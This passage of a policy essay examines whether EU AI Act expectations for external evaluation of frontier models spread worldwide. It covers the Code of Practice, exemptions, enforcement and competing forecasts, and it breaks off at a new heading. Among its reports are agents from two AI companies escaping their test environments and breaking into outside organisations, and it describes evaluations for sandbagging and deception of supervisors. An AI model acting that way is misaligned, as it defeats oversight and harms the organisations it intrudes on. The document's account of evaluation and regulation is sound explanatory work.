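# The Brussels effect and external evaluation of frontier AI models: how far EU testing expectations shape practice worldwide

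## The Brussels effect and the EU rules for frontier models

Since August 2025, EU law has placed safety duties on the companies that provide the most capable AI models, and the EU expects, with some exceptions, that people outside the company will test such a model before it goes on sale there. EU law does not cover customers in places such as the United States or Japan. A US company that sells one of these models worldwide therefore has to decide whether to offer those customers a model that has gone through the same outside tests, or to do outside testing only for the EU.

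The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. It occurs, for example, when a company tests its models for users everywhere because an EU rule makes that the sensible course. Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, coined the term in a 2012 article, *The Brussels Effect*, and developed the theory in a 2020 book of the same name. She argues that the EU, often described as a declining power, regulates much of world commerce without negotiating treaties or threatening anyone, because companies want access to its market and then find it convenient to follow its rules everywhere.

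### Reaching abroad and spreading abroad

Extraterritorial reach is the direct application of a law to firms based abroad, for instance because they sell in the EU. Such a law can bind a foreign company without changing anything the company does outside the lawmaker's territory. The EU's law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, applies to providers outside the EU if they supply the European market, as Gao (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This kind of reach is not new to exporters. Maria Patrin recalled in her review, *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect* (2021), that she used to travel regularly to Japan as a consultant to brief manufacturers on the latest EU legislation.

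Those manufacturers could have made one product for Europe and another for everyone else, but they did not. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the 2012 article, Bradford uses the term "de facto Brussels effect" for cases where a firm adapts to an EU rule for its European sales and then applies the rule worldwide. This does not require any foreign government to act. Many firms would prefer a laxer standard but adopt the EU's because the alternatives cost more, which Bradford describes as "involuntary incentives."

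The de jure Brussels effect is the adoption of EU-style law by other states. In Bradford's original account, it follows from the de facto effect. Exporters that have already paid to meet the EU standard lobby their own governments to impose it at home, so that domestic competitors bear the same costs. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford added other channels. EU rules are easy to copy because they are detailed and available in many languages, and the EU offers technical help to governments that want to copy them. Often, though, companies follow EU rules without their governments adopting similar laws. Bradford's examples are US rules on competition, privacy and food safety, which remained different from the EU's while much of global business followed the EU's. Looking only at legislation would therefore miss much of the effect, and for AI testing,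 company conduct matters at least as much.

### Bradford's five conditions

Most EU rules are not adopted outside the EU. Bradford argues that one jurisdiction can set a standard for world commerce only when five conditions are all met.

Market size matters because a foreign firm adapts to a rule only if access to the market is worth more than the cost of adapting. The EU has a directive on scrapped cars that governs recyclable parts and toxic heavy metals. It had almost no effect on American carmakers, which sold virtually no cars in Europe, but Korean and Japanese carmakers with a strong European business adjusted.

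Regulatory capacity is the expertise, institutions and, above all, authority to punish that a regulator needs to turn a large market into influence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has much of this capacity in competition law, where it imposed record fines on companies such as Microsoft and Intel and made them change how they did business. It has little in corporate taxation, because the member states kept that power.

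The rules must also be strict, since a firm that meets the strictest standard will usually satisfy the laxer ones too. Bradford credits EU regulation with the disappearance of soft plastic toys from McDonald's Happy Meals in the United States. EU rules are not always the strictest, however, and the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 went further on corporate governance. Where two regulators are each stricter on different points, a firm that cannot separate its markets may follow a combination stricter than either regulator requires.

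The Brussels effect also depends on whether the target of regulation can move elsewhere. Bradford calls targets that cannot move "inelastic". A shipowner who dislikes one country's rules can sail under another flag, and traders facing a transaction tax can move their trades to a different financial centre. But families buying groceries in Lyon stay where they are, so a food company has to meet EU standards to sell to them.

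These four conditions give the EU extraterritorial reach, but a rule spreads only if the firm's product or conduct is also non-divisible, meaning that the firm cannot meet one standard in the EU and another elsewhere, or cannot do so cheaply. Cosmetics are an example, since separate formulas for different continents would have cost more than they saved. After the EU adopted its chemicals regulation, known as REACH, Revlon and L'Oréal reformulated all their products to comply with it, and Estée Lauder applied a single safety standard to 95% of its production.

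Scale economies like these are the most common source of non-divisibility, but Bradford also describes legal and technical ones. In 2001 the Commission prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell after the American authorities had cleared it. That ended the deal worldwide, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Google adjusted its operations worldwide because it could not easily isolate the data it collected in Europe. Reputation can have the same result. Bradford observed in the 2021 interview that some firms could separate their markets but choose not to, because they would rather not tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better protection.

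DVDs, by contrast, are divisible. Film distributors gave discs region codes, which let them set different release dates, prices and content restrictions in each part of the world at little expense. Wages and holidays are divisible too, since a multinational that follows EU labour law in Belgium can ignore it in Texas. Bradford writes that in cases like these the EU can get firms to comply with its standard but cannot globalise it. A non-divisible product can also become divisible over time, because a strict rule gives firms a reason to invent ways of separating their markets.

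Bradford has said that the theory depends mostly on this last condition, and so does the dispute about AI. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung (2022) restated it as a comparison of two costs. A company that has already built a compliant product for Europe weighs the cost of differentiation (developing and maintaining a second, non-compliant version) against the cost of non-differentiation (giving customers elsewhere a product that may be more expensive or less useful because it meets EU rules). If differentiation would cost more, the company offers the EU version everywhere. Differentiation tends to be expensive when compliance requires what they call "early forking", a change to some fundamental feature early in development, after which the company has to run two technology stacks in parallel.

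Siegmann and Anderljung wrote about a draft of the AI Act that put most of its requirements on "high-risk" products, an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. They thought the Act might still have a de facto Brussels effect on these models, because developers would want products that others built on them to meet EU requirements by default. The final Act regulates general-purpose models directly.

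### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Much of it covers particular uses of AI, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind well-known chatbots. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines use a working threshold that counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

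Within that group, the Act singles out general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. This is a risk specific to the most powerful capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market, that can spread at scale, for instance through harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training computation passes 10^25 operations, a hundred times the working threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can also place a model in the category on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts, and it can change the threshold as technology changes. The category roughly covers the models of the frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI at or near the highest current capability.

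The EU AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. *Article 55* also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. These providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level and report to the regulator without undue delay when something goes wrong. The Commission's list of these risks includes cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

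As worded, Article 55 would let a company do all this testing with its own staff. The expectation that outsiders take part comes from the Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act. A company can refuse to sign the Code and show compliance another way, but it cannot opt out of Article 55. The Code's influence on testing therefore depends partly on how hard the alternative proves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, requires the Commission to assess whether such codes cover the duties in the Act and to publish its conclusions.

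The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities share enforcement of other parts of the Act, but the Commission has exclusive competence over these models, so a frontier developer deals with one regulator instead of 27.

The duties on providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) set out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion therefore faces a maximum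 fine of €600 million, even if its European sales are modest.

It is unclear whether the AI Office will use these powers enough to meet Bradford's condition of regulatory capacity. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside the test environment. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, and he called on the AI Office to be more active.

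In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to postpone the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amendment did not change the start date for the rules on general-purpose models, so reports in 2026 that the EU had delayed the AI Act did not concern them.

Most of a provider's duties are triggered when it places the model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before then, as shown in the consolidated text that Osborne Clarke published as *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that sells a model only outside the EU, or uses it only in its own offices abroad, is in a different legal position from one that launches it in the EU.

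### External evaluation

In an external evaluation, people independent of a model's developer test the model's dangerous capabilities, tendencies or safeguards. The developer typically gives a small team access to the model days or weeks before release. To learn how much the model would help an attacker, the team might have it look for exploitable flaws in software or question it about the steps needed to produce a pathogen. Testers may also place the model in a simulated workplace and watch whether it deceives the people supervising it. To test safeguards, they act as attackers and try to persuade the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They then report to the developer, which often publishes a summary in the system card, a public document that describes the model and the tests run on it.

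Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Others are independent research organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, or specialist firms that developers hire. The value of their findings depends heavily on their access to the model. A team that can only send questions to the finished product will learn less than one that can also test a version without safeguards and read the model's intermediate reasoning. Without a legal requirement, the developer decides which kinds of access a team gets. Under the AI Office's separate power to evaluate models, the regulator checks a provider's compliance and the provider does not choose the examiner.

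Frontier model developers may settle on a single evaluation practice that meets the strictest rules they face, and sell the same tested model in every market. They may instead treat outside testing as a European requirement, launch in the EU later or on different terms, and do less testing for other markets. They may also sell the tested model worldwide while the reports, deadlines and dealings with the regulator remain in Europe. Or they may test everywhere for reasons that have little to do with the EU, in which case the worldwide practice would not be a Brussels effect.

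## What the EU expects of external evaluators

Article 55 lets providers test their models with their own staff. The Act comes closest to asking for outside evaluators in *Recital 114*, which refers to adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", so even this wording allows a company to do all its testing in-house. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law that guide its interpretation but create no duties.

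The Code of Practice is more demanding. Appendix 3.5 of its Safety and Security chapter, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers external evaluation. A provider that signs the Code commits to having qualified outsiders, as well as its own staff, evaluate the model before it is placed on the EU market. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow this chapter. They warned that the Act's computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones.

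### The risks that need outside testing

The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. Every provider has to consider four:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model might make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack much more damaging.
- Loss of control: people might lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.
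- Cyber offence: the model might enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.
- Harmful manipulation: the model might help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to critical infrastructure, privacy or public mental health. They need an outside evaluation of any they identify, too. A single evaluator will rarely be enough, because a team that specialises in software exploits may know little about virology or persuasion.

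### Qualifications, access and time

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider and reaches its conclusions free of the provider's control. The definition does not specify how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer, which matters for small firms that developers pay to test their models. The AI Office was still working on this in June 2026. Its *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July, on how independent and how well qualified external evaluators should be.

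The Code requires evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk and to have experience testing models. They must also have security procedures and agree to protect any commercial secrets their work requires them to access. For evaluation teams in general, Appendix 3.4 suggests signs of expertise: a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in the field.

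The same appendix covers what the provider must give the evaluators. Where appropriate, they should see the model's chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering) and technical data from inside the network, such as the numerical signals that pass between its layers. They should also be able to test the version with the fewest safeguards. An ordinary release refuses dangerous requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could get from the model after defeating its safeguards. To interpret their results, evaluators may also need the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message), relevant training data and earlier test results.

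Evaluators need time to design or adapt their tests, fix errors in them, run them and analyse the results. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. This is an example, not a minimum, so a provider can argue that a shorter test was enough. The provider must also supply enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineering help to fix bugs that would make the model look less capable than it is.

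The Code requires external evaluations to meet the same scientific standards as internal ones, including that other researchers could reproduce the results. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the attackers they have in mind would. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms.

Appendix 3.5 forbids the provider from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' express permission. A provider that kept the questions could train its next model to answer them, and the evaluators would have to write new ones to learn anything.

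Much of this depends on what "adequate" and "appropriate" mean for a particular model. The developer decides that first, and the AI Office can challenge the decision only once it knows what access the evaluators received.

### When a provider can go without outsiders

The Code exempts a model from external evaluation for a given risk if it is "similarly safe or safer" than what Appendix 2 calls a safe reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if no outsider ever tested it. For a later reference model, the provider must have completed a full risk assessment, concluded that the risks were acceptable and sent a Model Report to the AI Office. In either case, the provider must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

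The provider then compares the new model with the reference model. It must foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. On lightweight benchmarks of both general and risk-relevant abilities, the new model must score no higher than the reference, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The provider must also know of no difference in behaviour or safeguards that could make the new model materially more dangerous.

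Suppose a company launches a model in March after full external evaluation. In June it releases a cheaper, faster version with the same tools and safeguards, which scores slightly lower on general benchmarks and on tests for each of the four risks. The company can sell the June version without external evaluation, but it has to justify the exemption in its Model Report.

In October the same company launches a new flagship model that solves many more hacking tasks and can work unattended for a day. The model needs outside testing for cyber offence, and probably for biological risks as well, because the comparison covers general ability and the new model is much more capable overall. The company could avoid outside testing for biological risks only by showing that the improvement was minor and did not materially increase those risks.

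If the company upgrades its March model so much that the earlier safety justification may no longer hold, it must repeat the assessment before releasing the upgrade, even if the model keeps its name. It must also update the Model Reports of its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. It can reuse any earlier tests that are still appropriate.

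Small gains could still add up to a large one without an outside test if each exempted minor release became the reference for the next. Appendix 2 does not explicitly specify whether an exempted model can serve as a reference, though it does require a safety margin in the comparison. If a reference model loses that status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

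A provider can also go ahead if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company making the October flagship might find teams to test for biological and cyber risks but nobody to test for manipulation. It could still launch the model, but it would have to allow for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk of manipulation was acceptable.

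If the company issued its call for evaluators only when the model was ready, and then gave them the suggested time, it would launch 40 business days, or eight weeks, later. That is a long time when competitors release new models every few months. The company could avoid much of this delay by recruiting evaluators during training.

The Model Report is the main safeguard against a half-hearted search for external evaluators. A provider that used none must show in the report that it met the conditions for an exemption. A provider that did use them must explain its choice and describe the access and resources they received, or arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly. It must also attach any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain whether their findings influenced its decision to release the model.

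External evaluators control the publication of their findings, but they cannot veto a model's release. If they consider a model too dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer makes the decision under the Code and has to defend it to the AI Office. The AI Office may not see the evaluators' reports until after the release. If it believes a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

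### Outside testing after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 of the Code separately requires providers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chains of thought where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Providers can give access online, on their own premises or hardware, or by publishing the model for download. The exemption for similarly safe or safer models also applies to this duty.

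Developers still choose who gets this access, but they have to publish their criteria for judging applications. A university group that no company would have hired before a launch could therefore apply. The Code does not specify how many evaluators are enough.

Researchers who try to make a commercial model misbehave may breach its terms of use, and the company could close their accounts or sue them. Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for their testing or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, unlawfully access users' confidential data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because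 publication would materially increase the risk.

The company may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it may not train its models on the test runs without permission. Testing after release cannot prevent a dangerous launch, but it gives outsiders more time and lets them study how the model behaves in the products people use.

### How the clause changed

The November 2024 first draft of the Code required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". It named the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as possible testers, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The experts might also review some of the evidence the developer had collected.

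The third draft, in March 2025, kept external assessment before release, except for models that a provider could show to be sufficiently safe, and added exploratory external assessment after release. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, complained that the draft still contained burdensome external risk assessments.

The final text of July 2025 kept outside testing before and after release. Its clause on external evaluation no longer named the AI Office as a possible tester, and the text gave companies a way to proceed if they could not find an evaluator. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs wrote that drafting it had required "difficult trade-offs" and dealing with "challenging legal constraints". They also hoped the chapter would become a starting point for global standards.

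The final 2025 text is more specific than the first version, from 2024, in which "sufficient" testing could have meant almost anything. It defines independence, lists the kinds of access evaluators may need and suggests how long testing should last. Developers can plan a worldwide release around these requirements and see when they may release a model without outside testing. Other governments can also copy the requirements.

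### How binding the expectation is

A developer that does not sign the Code has made none of these promises, but the EU AI Act requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. It could argue that thorough in-house testing is adequate, and the wording of Recital 114 would support this argument. But Article 55 also requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art. The more often signatories use outside evaluators, the harder it is to argue that internal testing alone meets that standard.

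Signing the Code of Practice does not prove compliance. Providers may rely on the Code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 55, a provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, but following the Code creates no such presumption.

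A signatory of the Code that skips outside testing does not automatically break the law. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine companies for infringing the Act, but the Code is not part of the Act, so the Commission would have to show that the company's evaluation fell short of Article 55. However, the company would lose its most convenient evidence of compliance, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

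In a published answer about the AI Office's new powers, the European Commission described informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice. It had already held such talks during the year before enforcement began and expected to intensify them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers have longer, until August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

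When talks with a company are not enough, the AI Office can request documents and information under Article 91. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of enforcement, because the regulator cannot judge compliance without reliable information about what models can do. The Office could ask a company to show which version of a model external evaluators tested, how long they had to test it, and what the company did about their findings.

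If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows this when the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A developer that failed to find its own evaluators could therefore still face an outside test.

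This kind of testing requires staff whom AI companies also want to hire. The Code's chairs recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no regulation to enforce but had attracted researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with higher pay and faster recruitment.

The EU AI Act Newsletter explains that Article 93 allows the Commission to require changes that reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Losing access to the European market could cost a developer more than the maximum fine. The Commission can also fine companies that give misleading answers or deny it access to a model. The company has a right to respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

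### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

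Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises the interview, reports that the Commission asked, among other things, what access developers gave external evaluators and how they followed up the evaluators' safety recommendations. The Commission did not send these questions to every developer of an advanced model, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

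MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reported that more than 30 companies worldwide received requests in this first round. That number overstates the scrutiny of model testing because, according to Nemko Digital, those requests concerned copyright and were separate from the ones about safety.

By 9 October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI systems escaped their developers' control and carried out cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The following week, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the EU's AI rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.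 The AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen again named external evaluation as one of the subjects, alongside security and the monitoring of how models are used.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on the Commission's questions to the two companies. A week earlier, the AI Office had briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes business and civil society, on its enforcement work. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law, but if the AI Office finds the replies inadequate, it can evaluate the models itself.

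## Three views of how far the EU expectation will spread

The Code of Practice covers models offered in the EU, but developers may test differently for customers elsewhere. Some researchers expect developers to adopt one worldwide practice that meets the EU's rules. Others argue that developers can keep their European obligations separate and will often have reason to. Still others regard the EU as one influence among several and doubt that any one government will set the standard.

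Most of these writers were not discussing external testing specifically. The two most detailed arguments, both from 2022, predate the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so they need some adapting to apply to frontier developers.

### One worldwide practice

Siegmann and Anderljung made the fullest case that EU rules for AI would spread through companies' own choices. They turn their comparison between selling one version and maintaining two into a formula. A company that stays in the European market has to pay the fixed costs of complying with the EU rule in any case, so these do not affect the choice. It will sell the EU version outside Europe if:

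*R*₁ − *V*₁ > *R*₂ − *V*₂ − *F* − *D*

*R*₁ is the revenue it would earn outside the EU from the compliant product, and *V*₁ is the variable cost of compliance, which grows with sales. *R*₂ and *V*₂ are the same quantities for the non-compliant product. *F* is the fixed cost of making that product meet other countries' rules, and *D* is the cost of maintaining two products instead of one.

Outside testing does well on this formula because an evaluation costs about the same whether ten million or a hundred million people use the model afterwards, so *V*₁ is close to zero. A developer that has paid for outside testing to launch in France can sell the tested model in Japan without paying again. The main drawback is delay, because *R*₁ falls if customers in Japan have to wait for the evaluators to finish.

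Siegmann and Anderljung then go through Bradford's conditions and change several of them. They estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world market for AI, and they add market structure to market size as a condition. Rules can spread only if multinational companies dominate an industry, and they spread more easily if those companies are few, because the companies can then all choose the same policy without any of them losing ground to a competitor. Google and Facebook, for example, both applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide. Frontier developers are also few, and most of them sell in many countries.

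For its rules to spread, the EU has to be stricter than other jurisdictions on only some points. Siegmann and Anderljung expected US federal rules to stay laxer, partly because regulating risk had become a partisan issue there since the 1990s. They thought China might regulate private companies more strictly than the EU. But the largest Chinese technology companies mostly sold at home, and many foreign companies already made separate products for China, so Chinese rules were less likely to shape products elsewhere.

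Their version of regulatory capacity includes both the power to punish and the skill to write rules that cost little to follow. They also counted moving first, because a company that has already adapted to one regime tends to keep its arrangements, and governments that legislate later have a reason to stay compatible with it. They were less sure that the EU would employ enough people to enforce the Act.

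They also apply inelasticity to customers outside the EU. These customers can choose a competitor's non-compliant product, so the EU version must not be much worse or more expensive. It may be more attractive if buyers cannot judge safety themselves and treat EU compliance as a sign of quality. External testing does not itself make a model slower or less capable, but safeguards that a developer adds because of the results might.

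Making a separate version of a product for the EU costs much less when compliance requires only a late change than when the versions must split early in development. Markus Anderljung gave an example in a 2022 debate with Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank (Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*). If a company can comply by changing a filter on its model's outputs, it can cheaply do so for Europe alone. Tesla similarly used a software update to limit its Autopilot driving system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

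Rules about a company's internal processes can also spread. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to apply new risk management systems worldwide, because most of the cost may lie in setting them up. Findings from such a system are also hard to confine to Europe. If European testing reveals a danger, an American court could conclude that the company had good reason to expect the same danger in its American product. This argument is especially strong for frontier models, because a developer often sells the same model in both places.

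They tentatively concluded that a de facto effect was likely for parts of the Act, and that for general-purpose models it would depend partly on whether compliance required changes in training. After the EU adopted the final Act, *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024), from the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, went further and predicted that large American developers would generally comply even at home. Many of the Act's requirements affect work before or during training, so a company that wanted a non-compliant model for other markets might have to train it separately.

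Bradford was also optimistic, writing in her 2023 book *Digital Empires* that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". Ben Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, quotes this passage but points out that the book never mentions ChatGPT or any other large language model. Bradford (2025) called the American retreat from AI governance an opportunity for Europe to lead, which it should not abandon "out of appeasement or misplaced fear". This is more advice to the EU than a forecast. The chairs of the Code also expressed a hope rather than a forecast when they wrote that its safety chapter could become a starting point for global standards.

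This case applies less well to external testing because it assumes that compliance reaches deep into the product. External evaluators examine a model that already exists, so a developer can release it outside Europe before they finish, without training a second model. The Center for AI Policy recognised that evaluations could delay launches and named this as the one reason a company might offer separate products, but called the incentive "tenuous". That is plausible if evaluators work while the developer is still preparing its launch, but less so if a late search for evaluators adds eight weeks.

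The EU's strictness is also less certain than it seemed in 2022. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* cites a Reuters report that the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act after large technology companies pushed back. The delay did not cover the duties to test general-purpose models. Still, a company that expects the EU to relax its rules has less reason to change its worldwide practice to fit them.

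### Separate compliance

In the 2022 Brookings article *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Engler challenged EU policymakers' hope that the first comprehensive AI law would become the world's standard. He predicted a limited Brussels effect that would vary with how companies build and sell their products. A medical device manufacturer saves money by running one production line, so EU rules for AI in these devices would probably affect those sold elsewhere. Software developers have more freedom because "code is far more flexible" than a conveyor belt.

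Engler's main example is hiring software. A vendor may build a separate model for each job opening, and different regions already need different models because of language. The vendor can follow the EU's rules for its European models and choose which of them to follow elsewhere. It might keep performance logs everywhere, since these are useful and cost little once the logging system exists. It would be less likely to pay for human oversight or active quality management where no law required them. Engler comes closest to discussing external evaluation when he says he thought companies might test their non-EU models less scrupulously because no regulator could check.

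By contrast, he expected changes LinkedIn made for the EU to affect its whole platform, because its algorithms learn from a single worldwide network of users and the company cannot easily isolate a European model. His article made no forecast for general-purpose models. In the debate published by Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, he called a proposal to regulate them "deeply confused", partly because it did not define them properly. Anderljung thought these models would eventually need rules of their own.

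A company that can separate its European operations also needs a motive to do so. The simplest is to save money and time on customers whom EU law does not protect. Another is to limit legal exposure. Siegmann and Anderljung speculated that some companies might separate their products and risk management teams so that faults found in Europe would not count against them in other countries. The reasoning about American courts that favours a worldwide practice could therefore also lead a cautious legal department to keep European operations separate.

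The Act's fines add to the exposure. Tanya Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, objects that the EU bases maximum fines on a company's worldwide turnover, including businesses unrelated to AI. The critique, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, uses Microsoft as its example. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was on course for about $13 billion a year, less than 5% of the total. Nagrath cites the Act's highest ceiling, 7% of turnover, but that applies to banned uses of AI. The ceiling for providers of general-purpose models is 3%, which for Microsoft would be about $8.5 billion, or roughly two-thirds of its projected annual AI revenue.

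Nagrath also argues that the Act falls unfairly on American companies. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and only one is European. Chinese companies do little business in Europe, so they can spend on research what their American competitors spend on compliance. Nagrath wants the EU to simplify its rules and work more closely with Washington, and does not predict that American companies will comply separately.

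US political hostility to EU digital rules could encourage American developers to limit their use of EU testing standards to Europe. According to World Commerce Review, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked tariff relief to reform of the EU's digital rules. In April 2026 another senior official, Jacob Helberg, blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts large online platforms, for "90 percent of issues" in transatlantic cooperation on AI leadership and competitiveness. Neither statement was about testing models, but an American developer may not want to tell a government this hostile to EU rules that it applies them to American customers.

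Separate compliance can take several forms, which affect users outside Europe very differently. The mildest is to prepare some documents only for the EU. A developer could have outsiders test its model before launching it anywhere, sell that model everywhere, and send its Model Report only to the AI Office. Users in Brazil would get the same tested model as users in Spain, but Brazil's government would know less about it.

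A developer could also release the same model later in the EU. It might launch in the United States once its own staff had finished testing, and in Europe after outside evaluators had completed their work. American users would benefit from any faults the evaluators helped to fix, but only after using the model for weeks without those fixes.

Making a special version for the EU, with extra safeguards or fewer abilities, is harder. *The EU AI Act*, a September 2026 briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, warns that running different models in different regions often takes a prohibitive amount of computing power. Finally, a developer could keep a model out of the EU entirely. The firm thinks uncertainty about the Act's reach could delay some products or features in Europe, or prevent their release there.

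Engler's distinction between hiring software and LinkedIn is a problem for this view. A frontier developer trains a few very expensive models and offers them worldwide, rather than building a small one for each customer, so in this respect it resembles LinkedIn more than the hiring vendor. Engler's reasoning would therefore favour a worldwide response to rules that change the model itself. The case for separate compliance is stronger for duties that leave the model unchanged, such as filing a report or waiting for outside testers before a launch.

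The legal motive for separating operations is also weaker than it looks, because the ceiling on fines depends on worldwide turnover whether or not a company separates them. Only leaving the EU removes the risk, and American companies have a lot to lose there. Nagrath reports that their chatbots account for more than 95% of European chatbot traffic.

### The EU as one influence among several

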